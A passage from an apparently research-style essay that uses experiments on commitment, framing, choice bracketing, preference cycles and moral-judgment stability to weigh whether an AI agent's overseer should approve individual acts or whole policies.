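Every way of playing these games has an expected profit of zero, so expected profit cannot show whether the plan is better. The plan may appeal to people because they misjudge small probabilities. To try to settle the matter, Heimer and colleagues had 160 new participants play one round and then state the most they were willing to lose and to gain in total, counting the first result. On average, the limit for gains was nearly three times the limit for losses, and the answers did not differ significantly between those who had won the first round and those who had lost it. Heimer and colleagues conclude that plans are the better guide to what is good for people.

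This result comes fairly close to showing that the later self agrees with the plan, since these people had already won or lost. However, the researchers asked them for a maximum loss and a maximum gain, the same question they asked the planners. The study shows that people in the middle of a game will agree with a plan when asked this question, but it doesn't establish that the question reveals their preferences better than asking whether they want to play again.

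The same research shows that an unenforced plan may achieve little. Another 149 people set limits before finding out whether the limits would bind them. Those who learned they could override their limits were just as willing to start gambling as those who learned they could not. But of those who could override their limits and reached one, 81 percent kept gambling. Similarly, an overseer who approves an investment policy but can overrule the agent on any trade may take risks she would have avoided had she foreseen how often she would overrule the agent.

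### Tickets for two families

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) gives less reason to suspect that the later choice was a lapse than the experiments on work and gambling do. Students at the University of California, San Diego, divided 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan households, and the household with the winning ticket would receive $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the tickets, often unevenly, and the student assigned the other ten. In all, 702 people took part in the various versions of the experiment.

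Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to household A. Most people then give their own ten to household B, so that each household has a 50 percent chance. If the student then learns that one of her ten tickets is the winner, but not which one, household B is certain to win unless she reassigns some of them. The most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances at first and then, after this news, to split her ten tickets equally between the households.

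Each decision looks fair, but together they give household A a 75 percent chance of winning. It wins half the time with one of the computer's tickets and a quarter of the time with one of the student's. The student's first assignment already matched each of the 20 tickets to a household. If she cared only about giving each household an equal chance beforehand, learning that one of her own tickets had won would give her no reason to change that assignment.

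Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people saw their second decision as a lapse, in which case they should want to prevent it. About 40 percent strictly preferred to commit to their first assignment, and about 30 percent to stay free to change it. But people who tended to switch were overrepresented among those who wanted to stay free. Many of those who chose to commit rarely switched anyway and may have wanted only to avoid entering their answers twice.

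In another version, students had to say in advance what should happen if one of their own tickets won. Many assigned their tickets to equalise the overall chances, then asked for them to be divided evenly if the winning ticket was among them. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for treating the two households equally in whatever decision one is making. People who follow this simple rule choose differently before and after the draw without changing their minds about what is right.

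The researchers contrast this with an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Abby wins. Ben argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred a coin toss to simply giving the treat to either child. She refuses because he has had his chance. She is resolute in McClennen's sense, while many of the students acted more like a mother who would toss the coin again.

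Policy approval would not stop such an overseer from moving the tickets, because she would write the move into the policy. An outsider who wanted equal chances could say that her first assignment was better. But an agent that held her to that assignment would go against both her wishes after the draw and the instructions she would have given before it. The stakes here were small and fell on strangers, so people may behave differently when dividing their own money or time.

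### A choice for every contingency

In economics experiments, people using the strategy method state in advance what they will do in every situation that might arise, while those using the direct-response method respond to what actually happens. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player offers another a share of £10, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Under the strategy method, the second player says which offers she would accept instead of waiting to see the offer. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveys studies that compared the two methods.

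The strategy method is the laboratory procedure most like approving a policy in advance. The player chooses an act for each history that might occur, and the experimenter carries out the relevant one without asking her again. A statement of intention is a poorer match because she could go back on it. A choice between two dates, as in the study of work, is also a poorer match because it leaves out most of what an agent might encounter.

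*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* quotes Brandts and Charness as saying that, under standard game theory, people should make the same decisions in advance as in the moment. A player who prefers £2 to nothing should accept £2 whether the offer is imaginary or real. But an insulting offer may make her angrier when she actually receives it, and she may then refuse what she had planned to accept.

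Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of choices made in advance with choices made in the moment. Sixteen showed no difference, and the other 13 showed at least some. This suggests that people can often say in advance what they will want, at least in simple games. But a count of studies does not measure how large the differences are, and small experiments can miss real differences.

The gambling experiment by Heimer and colleagues also compared choices made in advance with choices made in the moment, and found a large difference, although its players could specify only two limits. The game could last many rounds, and players had to predict how they would feel after a series of wins or losses. In the ticket experiment, by contrast, many people's advance instructions matched what others did on the spot. Whether a plan holds up seems to depend on how much a person's judgment changes when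 they experience a situation rather than imagine it.

Most of these games end quickly, so players' values have little time to change. As in policy approval, players must decide what to do in every contingency, but the games don't reproduce the months between the gardener wanting beans and wanting flowers. They mostly test whether people can predict their own reactions, and predicting those well doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

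### Choosing to be bound

If people knew that their plans were better than their later choices, they should be willing to pay to be held to those plans. Augenblick and colleagues tested this in week 4 of their experiment. Participants would divide another batch of work twice, once in advance and again on the day, and they could choose whether the advance decision had a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of counting.

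When the choice was free, 59 percent wanted the advance decision to have the better chance of being carried out. Only 9 percent did when this cost them 25 cents, and 90 percent did when keeping their flexibility cost 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues warn against reading too much into these prices, because their method may not have been precise enough to detect small differences in value. Even so, most people did not seem to care much either way.

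The free choice was related to how people had behaved in the earlier round. Those who chose commitment had cut an average of 3.6 tasks from the day's work when the day came, compared with 0.9 for the others. By week 4 they had made a plan and departed from it, and most had done the work according to their later decision. Their choice is therefore some evidence that people who have gone back on a plan side with the plan. But it was also another choice made in advance, and in week 5 the same people again wanted to do less than they had planned.

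Wanting to be bound can also be a mistake. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 1,248 people, which offered contracts to help participants go to the gym more. The contracts imposed penalties or restrictions and could not earn anyone money, so the only reason to sign was to influence one's own behaviour. Many signed, and they exercised significantly more as a result.

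About half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Someone who struggles to get to the gym has no use for a contract that discourages her from going. Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and being inconsistent over time, or believing oneself to be. When they made people more aware of their inconsistency, fewer wanted contracts. If people had been signing because they understood their own weakness, more should have wanted them. The researchers attribute the demand partly to false beliefs and partly to errors in judging what a contract is worth.

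They estimate that the contracts raised attendance but left people worse off overall. Paying people a fixed amount per visit would have changed their behaviour as much, with better results for society. The estimate depends on a model of present bias, but it shows that a commitment can change what people do and still leave them worse off.

Other studies of commitment have had mixed results. *Self-Control at Work* describes a year-long field experiment in which data-entry workers could choose contracts that paid them less for low output and no more for high output. They chose such contracts 36 percent of the time, and using them raised output as much as an 18 percent increase in the rate of pay would have. These workers seem to have understood their self-control problem and found a useful remedy. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers set their own savings plans and penalties for falling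 behind. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 percent of the savers defaulted and lost money.

An agent could spare savers some of these losses. The gym contracts and savings plans left people to follow through themselves and charged them if they failed. An agent with authority over a bank account could make each deposit, so the overseer would never owe a penalty for forgetting. A bad plan would still hurt her, because unless the policy made an exception, the agent would make the deposit even in a month when she badly needed the cash.

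People can misjudge their need for commitment in either direction. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2019) gave people a tedious task while tempting them to browse the internet. The researchers found that demand for a device that removed the temptation was higher than it should have been. The economist Matthew Gibson, by contrast, found that present bias alone could not explain why people departed from their work plans. Optimism fitted the results, and it may explain why many people, like naive approvers, turn commitment down. Gibson suggests that showing people their own past choices could reduce procrastination. Before asking an overseer to approve a new policy, an agent that kept records could likewise show her how often she had reversed her earlier approvals.

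### Instructions for a future illness

During a severe episode, some people with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that they would want when well. A self-binding directive is a document in which a person tells doctors to overrule such a refusal. In those circumstances, it works like a policy without a deferral provision. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* explains that these directives are controversial because they let a clinician override what a patient says at the time on the grounds that the patient cannot make the decision properly.

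Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people who completed it, 565 explained their views in their own words. Among these, 82 percent endorsed self-binding directives, according to MD Psych Foundation's *Survey Study Examines Reasons For Endorsing Self-Binding Directives*. Of those supporters, 89 percent said their main reason was that their thinking and decisions become distorted when they are unwell.

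The people who answered may not be typical. *Why have I not been told about this?*, which also reports on 932 people from the charity's mailing list, gives a response rate of 5.6 percent. People with strong views about treatment may have been more likely to reply, and even more likely to write out their reasons. Approving of such directives in a survey is also easier than signing one. In the same paper, 88 percent said they wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64 percent had not done so.

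The survey shows that many people, while well, want to bind themselves for when they are ill. It does not show that treatment under a directive turned out better, or that those who received it were glad afterwards. Interest in self-binding was associated with having experienced compulsory treatment, so it is not limited to people who have never been through it. Healio's *Most patients with bipolar disorder support self-binding involuntary treatment directives* (2021) reports that Gergel also mentioned a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients, looking back, thought their involuntary treatment was justified. "A substantial proportion" need not mean a majority, and these patients had not necessarily asked for the treatment in advance.

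By the time a patient looks back and approves of having her refusal overridden, she has recovered, and her judgment is closer to what it was when she signed the directive. Her approval is good evidence for binding people through an episode they expect to end, especially if they have been through one before and can describe the signs. This evidence doesn't extend to permanent changes in preference, because a gardener who has permanently come to prefer flowers will never approve of the agent's having kept the beans.

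## Whether judging whole policies removes framing effects and contradictions

Policy approval groups many acts, which might help an overseer even if her values never changed. If she agrees to £2 of plant food each morning but would refuse £730 a year, the refusal looks wiser because it is based on the whole cost. Experiments confirm that grouping decisions prevents some clear mistakes, but a whole policy can also look better or worse depending on how it is described.

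### Two choices that go badly together

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two imaginary choices at once and told them to examine both before answering. The first was between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing. The second was between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

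Most students took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. 73 percent chose A and D, and 3 percent chose B and C. Adding the sure amount in each pair to both outcomes of its gamble gives the following totals.

| Pair | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| B and C | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

B and C together offer the same odds as A and D, with an extra $10 in either case. Decision theorists therefore say that B and C dominate A and D, and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose them. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these totals to another 86 students, all of them chose B and C.

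Tversky and Kahneman explain the first group's choices partly by the fact that each extra dollar gained or lost matters less to people than the one before. Gaining $240 therefore feels more than 24 percent as good as gaining $1,000, which favours taking the sure gain. Losing $750 feels more than three-quarters as bad as losing $1,000, which favours gambling on the loss. When they cut the stakes to one-fiftieth and had one participant in ten play for real money, 60 percent still chose A and D.

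Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the test in London with small real stakes and found a weaker effect. Of the 53 people who made the two choices separately, 28 percent chose the dominated pair, compared with none of the 45 who chose among the four combined gambles. In a survey of the American public with large imaginary stakes, the share fell from 66 percent to 6 percent when people saw the combined gambles.

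Tversky and Kahneman's students saw both choices together, and most still picked the worse pair. An overseer could make the same mistake with a policy that listed what the agent would do in each situation. She needs someone to add up the results, and an agent could do that. It could also show running totals to an overseer who approved acts one at a time, but these might come too late, because once she had accepted A, she could no longer choose B.

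Seeing the combined results does not always prevent the mistake. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, one pair of choices gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, while another gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. About half the people who made the two choices separately took the worse pair, and so did 29 percent of those who saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

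### Sure losses from ordinary caution

People can make dominated choices without Tversky and Kahneman's pattern of caution about gains and boldness about losses. Suppose an overseer judges each decision separately and worries less about a £100 risk when larger sums are involved. She values an even chance of £100 or nothing at £40, and an even chance of £1,100 or £1,000 at £1,048. Her agent brings her two offers:

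- £41 for certain, or an even chance of £100 or nothing
- £1,047 for certain, or an even chance of £1,100 or £1,000

She takes the £41 and the second gamble, so she ends up with either £1,041 or £1,141. With the first gamble and the £1,047, she would have had the same risk and ended up with either £1,047 or £1,147, which is £6 more either way.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair of offers exists for anyone who judges decisions separately, unless that person's dislike of a given risk stays exactly the same however much money is at stake. Few economists think this exception describes most people. The proof does not show how often such pairs come up in ordinary life. But an overseer may face many decisions, and one such pair among them is enough to make her choices as a whole worse than they could have been.

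Even someone with a constant dislike of risk can lose money by judging gambles separately when they depend on the same event. Suppose the agent holds one ticket that pays £10 if it rains on Saturday and another that pays £10 if it stays dry. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the overseer prefers £4 to an even chance of £10. If she is offered £4 for each ticket and considers the offers separately, she accepts both. She then has £8, when keeping both tickets would have guaranteed her £10. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers this kind of case. Anyone who judges gambles separately will choose a dominated combination in some series of related gambles, unless she cares only about the average payout.

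A sure-loss argument of this kind gives the overseer a reason to judge related decisions together, but it doesn't require her to change her attitude to risk. She can keep preferring £4 to an even chance of £10 and still refuse to sell both tickets for £8.

### Which decisions to group

In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) define broad bracketing as assessing the consequences of many choices together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. They conclude that broad bracketing generally leads to better results because it lets people take all the consequences of their actions into account, but that people often fail to do it even when they could. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89 percent of the decisions in their experiments narrowly, though the estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. They also found that more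 educated people were no less likely to choose dominated pairs.

Approving a policy is a form of broad bracketing, which means judging many decisions together, but no overseer can consider every decision at once. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion combinations. She will have to judge some decisions as a group and leave others out, and Read and colleagues argue that a narrower group sometimes leads to a better decision.

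Grouping choices can lead to inconsistent answers if the group is the wrong size, as a shopping question from Tversky and Kahneman shows. They asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, then learning that another branch of the store, twenty minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68 percent would make the trip. When the calculator cost $125 and the jacket $15, only 29 percent would. The saving was $5 and the total bill was $140 in both versions, so people who considered only the saving, or the whole purchase, would have had no reason to answer differently. Respondents seem to have compared the saving with the calculator's price, which takes in more than the saving alone but less than the whole purchase. An overseer might likewise approve a policy of driving across town to save money on seeds but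 reject a policy of driving as far for the same saving on a greenhouse.

### One patient or many

Grouping can also change a judgment when neither choice is plainly a mistake. In 1990 Redelmeier and Tversky reported that doctors made different decisions when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. They also gave students a scenario about a blood condition whose treatment was risky but did more good than harm on average. Students who considered one woman with the condition were more likely to recommend the treatment than those who considered many.

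Research on gambling would suggest the opposite. The economist Paul Samuelson observed in 1963 that someone may refuse a single even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but accept a hundred such bets. A single bet loses money half the time, while a hundred bets earn $5,000 on average and have less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money. If treating many patients were like placing many bets, the group should have made the risky treatment more attractive.

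In 1992 Redelmeier and Tversky found a result closer to Samuelson's. Doctors and students were more willing to recommend a risky treatment to a patient with chronic knee pain when they considered repeated treatments. The risks could balance out for that one patient, whereas in a group of women, benefits to some would not make up for harm to others. A doctor could reasonably care about that difference. But each woman would face the same odds whether the doctor thought about her alone or as one of many, so it is hard to see why the right treatment for her should depend on which the doctor did.

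The 1990 result may also be unreliable, because DeKay and colleagues tried to reproduce it in 2000 and could not. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that a doctor who writes a policy for all patients chooses better than one who decides for each patient separately. A policy might stop a doctor from treating similar patients differently, but it could also commit every patient to a treatment that the doctor would not have recommended to any of them individually.

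### Options seen alone or side by side

An overseer who approves acts may see one proposal at a time, while one who chooses a policy usually compares several. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies in which people ranked the same options differently depending on whether they saw them together or separately. In one study, participants imagined hiring someone to write programs in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered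 $32,700.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, argues that such reversals happen because some features are harder than others to judge without a comparison. The participants were students, so they knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but they could not tell whether 70 KY programs was a lot until they saw that someone else had written 10.

Hsee tested the explanation with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003 percent distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent distortion. All participants knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that most players had between 0.002 and 0.012 percent distortion. The table gives the average price participants were willing to pay.

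| Told the usual range? | How they saw the players | Better-sounding player | Larger player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, people who saw one player at a time favoured the larger one, and those who saw both favoured the better-sounding one. With the range, both groups favoured the better-sounding one. An overseer who approves acts one at a time might therefore get much of the benefit of comparing policies if her agent told her how each proposal compared with the usual alternatives.

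Sometimes the comparison clearly corrects an error. Hsee (1998) asked people to value a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware and a larger set that contained the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller one more highly, while people who saw both valued the larger one more highly. The larger set is at least as good for anyone who can throw away the broken pieces.

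But a comparison can draw attention to differences that will hardly matter later. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers, one attractive and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. In the store she can hear the difference, so she buys the ugly pair. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with, but she has to look at the speakers every day. Hsee and colleagues conclude that comparing options is probably better for finding the most valuable one, while judging an option alone may be better for predicting how much a person will enjoy it.

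Hsee and colleagues also cite an argument by the psychologist Eldar Shafir that applies directly to policy approval. People write policies by comparing possible cases, but the actual cases usually arise one at a time. In March a gardener might compare two planting policies and choose the one that yields slightly more beans, although it covers the beds with netting. By July she no longer thinks about how many beans the other policy would have yielded, but she sees the netting whenever she looks out of the window.

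### Punishments for different kinds of harm

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) propose testing whether judgments that people make separately, and that each seem sensible alone, still make sense together. They applied the test to punitive damages, which a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. They recruited 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Texas. Each person judged one case alone, then a second case in comparison with the first. One case involved a physical injury, such as a child hospitalized after a safety cap failed, and the other involved a financial harm, such as a company selling repainted cars as new.

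The typical award for an injury was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly. Sunstein and colleagues think that people judge an isolated case against others of the same kind, just as they call an eagle large and a cabin small although they know the cabin is bigger. A serious fraud therefore seems outrageous compared with other frauds, and people do not compare it with an injury to a child until they see the two cases together.

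Sunstein and colleagues regard the comparison as an improvement and the inconsistency as a form of injustice. But they reject showing juries a selection of other cases, partly because whoever chose the cases could push awards up or down. They also doubt that people have consistent moral intuitions for a better procedure to uncover, since people seem to form many preferences at the moment of choosing. If so, the jurors may have settled on $2.25 million only after reading about a fraud, and a different comparison might have produced a different award.

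The same problem can arise between policies. Sunstein and colleagues found that the fines American agencies impose tended to make sense within each agency's field but not across fields. Similarly, an overseer might approve one policy for her garden and another for her house, each consistent on its own, and find that the agent spends £50 to save a shrub but refuses to spend £20 on a broken step. She would notice the conflict only if she considered both policies together.

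### Descriptions of whole policies

In the best-known framing experiment, people chose between whole programmes before the event. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual "Asian disease" that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme.

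Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. The other had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die. The researchers saw the same reversal among doctors and university staff.

A second experiment is even closer to policy approval, because people had to choose in advance what they would do at a later stage. Different groups answered three versions of a question about a game, and one participant in ten played for real money.

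| Version | Chose $30 | Chose $45 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $45 | 78% | 22% |
| A 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, which offers the same two options; choose before the game starts | 74% | 26% |
| A 25 percent chance of $30, or a 20 percent chance of $45 | 42% | 58% |

The last two versions offer the same chances of the same prizes. Planning to take the sure $30 at the second stage gives a 25 percent chance of getting it, and planning to gamble there gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent chance of $45. Multiplying both options' chances by 0.25 should not change which is better, at least for an overseer who rates a policy by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. People seem to ignore the first stage because it affects both options equally, so the $30 feels certain even though they probably won't receive it.

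An agent could naturally describe a policy either way, by listing what it would do in each situation or by forecasting the overall results. An overseer who read the forecast might approve the plan to try for $45, then prefer the sure $30 if the agent reached the second stage. She would seem to have changed her mind between planning and acting, like many people in the experiments on advance choices, although her values might have stayed the same.

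Tversky and Kahneman report a similar finding about a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. People liked it less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. An overseer could likewise look more favorably on a policy for protecting the garden against pests if it were described in the second way, even though it would protect no more plants.

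Showing the overseer both descriptions would at least reveal the conflict. Tversky and Kahneman think that people who discover such a conflict usually want to reconsider. Adding up the results of the paired gambles shows which choice to drop, because one pair is better for anyone who likes money. No such sum is possible in the disease problem, so an overseer may see that the two descriptions match and still not know whether she wants to gamble with 600 lives.

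### A preference cycle

Judging whole policies also doesn't remove contradictions among preferences. The gardener with circular tastes prefers roses to lavender, lavender to dahlias, and dahlias to roses. She could arrive at this cycle by a fairly sensible rule, such as ranking the flowers on three features and preferring whichever of two flowers does better on most of them.

| Feature | Best | Second | Worst |
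|---|---|---|---|
| Scent | Roses | Lavender | Dahlias |
| Ease of care | Lavender | Dahlias | Roses |
| Colour | Dahlias | Roses | Lavender |

Roses beat lavender on scent and colour, lavender beats dahlias on scent and ease of care, and dahlias beat roses on ease of care and colour. She could break this cycle by deciding how much each feature matters, but suppose she has no view on that.

The bed starts with roses. Each replacement costs £1, and she thinks every change to a flower she prefers is worth the money. Under act approval, if she considers one offer at a time, she goes from roses to dahlias to lavender and back to roses, and loses £3. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that looks for acts she will approve could find all three changes by itself, even if nobody is trying to swindle her.

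Under policy approval she can see where each plan ends. There are four:

- Keep the roses and pay nothing.
- End with dahlias and pay £1.
- End with lavender and pay £2.
- End with roses and pay £3.

She can reject the last plan, because the first gives her the same flowers for £3 less. But her preferences among the other three still form a cycle. She prefers dahlias for £1 to free roses, since she would pay £1 to swap roses for dahlias. She prefers lavender for £2 to dahlias for £1, since she would pay another £1 to swap dahlias for lavender. And she prefers free roses to lavender for £2, since she likes roses better and they cost less.

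Suppose the agent shows her two of these plans, drops the one she likes less, and then asks her to choose between the winner and the third. Her final choice depends entirely on the order in which she sees the plans.

| First comparison | Winner | Shown last | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free roses or dahlias for £1 | Dahlias for £1 | Lavender for £2 | Lavender for £2 |
| Dahlias for £1 or lavender for £2 | Lavender for £2 | Free roses | Free roses |
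| Free roses or lavender for £2 | Free roses | Dahlias for £1 | Dahlias for £1 |

She always chooses the plan that the agent shows last. She could even end up with the plan she was supposed to reject. If the agent uses the first order and then offers roses for £3 against lavender for £2, she will take the roses, because she thinks switching from lavender to roses is worth another £1. She would reject the £3 roses if she saw them next to the free roses, but the agent dropped the free roses after the first comparison.

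If all the plans were on one page, she could cross out roses for £3, but she would still have to choose among the other three, and her choice could depend on what else was on the page. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option to a pair changed the usual differences between seeing options together and seeing them alone. Without trying to influence her, the agent could leave out lavender because it assumed she would not want it, and she would then choose dahlias.

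Policy approval still limits her losses. Under act approval she could go on paying £3 for every trip around the cycle, while a fixed plan costs her at most £3 in total, and nothing if she keeps the roses. Judging the whole plan in advance also prevents her separate approvals from working against each other. But the order in which she saw the plans one day in March can then decide what the agent does in the garden all summer, whereas a misleading description of one act need not affect how she judges the next if she approves them one at a time.

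## How much judgments shift, and whether the shift is change or noise

If the gardener had compared the planting plans on a different day in March, she might have chosen differently, even seeing them in the same order. People often give different answers to the same question, and how an agent should respond depends on the reason. If the difference is noise, meaning random variation around a settled view, the agent should average several answers or keep to one she considered carefully, because otherwise it would dig up beds on a whim. If she has changed her mind through experience or reflection, there is a case for following the later answer, since the agent would otherwise go on growing beans she no longer wants.

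### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including the years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session and could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts rearranged so that people would not remember the pairs.

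The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

These figures are larger than they look. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would depart from their most common answer only about 34 percent of the time, because whichever answer came up more often would count as theirs. The measure also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chose patient A three times and then patient B three times gets the same score as one who alternated between them, although only the first seems to have changed their mind.

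Keswani and colleagues used the weight each person gave to the eight facts in other pairs to estimate how difficult a pair was for that person. People changed their answers more often when these weights made the two patients nearly equal. They also changed more often if they considered more facts or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just noise, because they are related to how people think. But noise would produce much the same link with difficulty, since a passing mood can tip a close decision more easily than a clear one.

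Changes in how people weighed the facts are better evidence that some people's views really changed. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions matched slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). If people had only been giving noisy answers around a fixed view, the time between sessions should have made no difference.

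The researchers then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few facts at first and fewer later |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Used more facts at first and fewer later |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many facts in much the same way |
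| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Kept using many facts but often changed their weights |

The people with unsteady answers and shifting models were the hardest to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the people who were steady on both measures. Predictions for this group also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training, and this decline was statistically significant for networks trained on three of the four sessions tested. An agent that predicts its overseer's ratings, as Christiano proposed, would have the same difficulty with such an overseer.

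The people who came to use fewer facts may have been tired, in which case an agent should probably ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. Keswani and colleagues think researchers need people's reasons, as well as their choices, to tell which explanation is right. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports such reasons from interviews about the same kind of decision. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when an interviewer asked them to explain their view. Averaging their earlier and later answers would have discarded what they had just worked out by reflecting.

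The kidney study lasted only days, and its participants were members of the public, not doctors. They judged only particular cases and did not choose repeatedly between rules, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longest. The study therefore does not show that judgments about policies are steadier than those about acts.

An earlier study of the same task, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), helps show how much of the apparent change is noise. It held up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the larger of its two experiments analysed the answers of 52 people. Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time for pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86 to 88 percent of the time for three controversial pairs. All but five people changed an answer to a repeated pair at least once.

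Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one. For one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to separate sessions. As a check, they generated answers from a fixed rule whose first step was to favour whoever had waited longer, then fitted models to those answers in the same way.

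| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions by the same person | 79.6% |
| Two sets of answers from the fixed rule | 88.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |

Models of the fixed rule still disagreed about 11 percent of the time because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. That is more than half of the 20 percent disagreement between sessions by the same person. The same problem probably explains some of the shifting models in the larger study.

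### Instructions for the end of life

In medicine, patients can record well in advance which treatments they would accept if they became too ill to decide. These records are useful only if the patients' wishes last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked patients about such treatments more than once, and found that preferences were stable overall. But *Same, same, but different?* notes in its summary of earlier research that results vary widely between studies.

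Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues say that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

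The number of times researchers ask makes a large difference to how many patients seem unstable, but it would even if nobody changed their mind. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she gives a different answer at least once. Suppose a patient has a settled view but randomly gives the wrong answer 15 percent of the time. If she is asked n times, the chance that her answers differ at least once is 1 − 0.85ⁿ − 0.15ⁿ. This is about 26 percent if she is asked twice, 56 percent for five times and 68 percent for seven, so more than half of such patients would seem unstable in a study that asked five times.

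Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each extra assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their minds, while study length had no significant effect. Slow drift should build up over time, so this pattern fits noise or passing moods better, though 15 studies may be too few to detect drift. Some studies also linked the changes to depression, a recent hospital stay, or how well patients understood their prognosis. A patient who changes her instructions because she has learned that her cancer is incurable is responding to new information, which is neither noise nor preference drift.

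In the review, Murali and colleagues also compared general goals, such as extending life or reducing pain, with preferences about particular treatments, and found no difference in how often patients changed them. This is some evidence against assuming that an overseer's general policies will be steadier than her judgments about individual acts.

However, some goals may be more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked how important frail older people found six aims over 24 weeks. At least 80 percent gave stable ratings throughout for each of five aims, including comfort and independence, but only 61 percent did so for extending life. People might find it harder to decide how important extending life is because it can conflict with several of the other aims.

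Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on documents written beforehand. That would be a move towards act approval, but it offers limited help to a patient who can no longer say what she wants.

### A hundred acts or one policy

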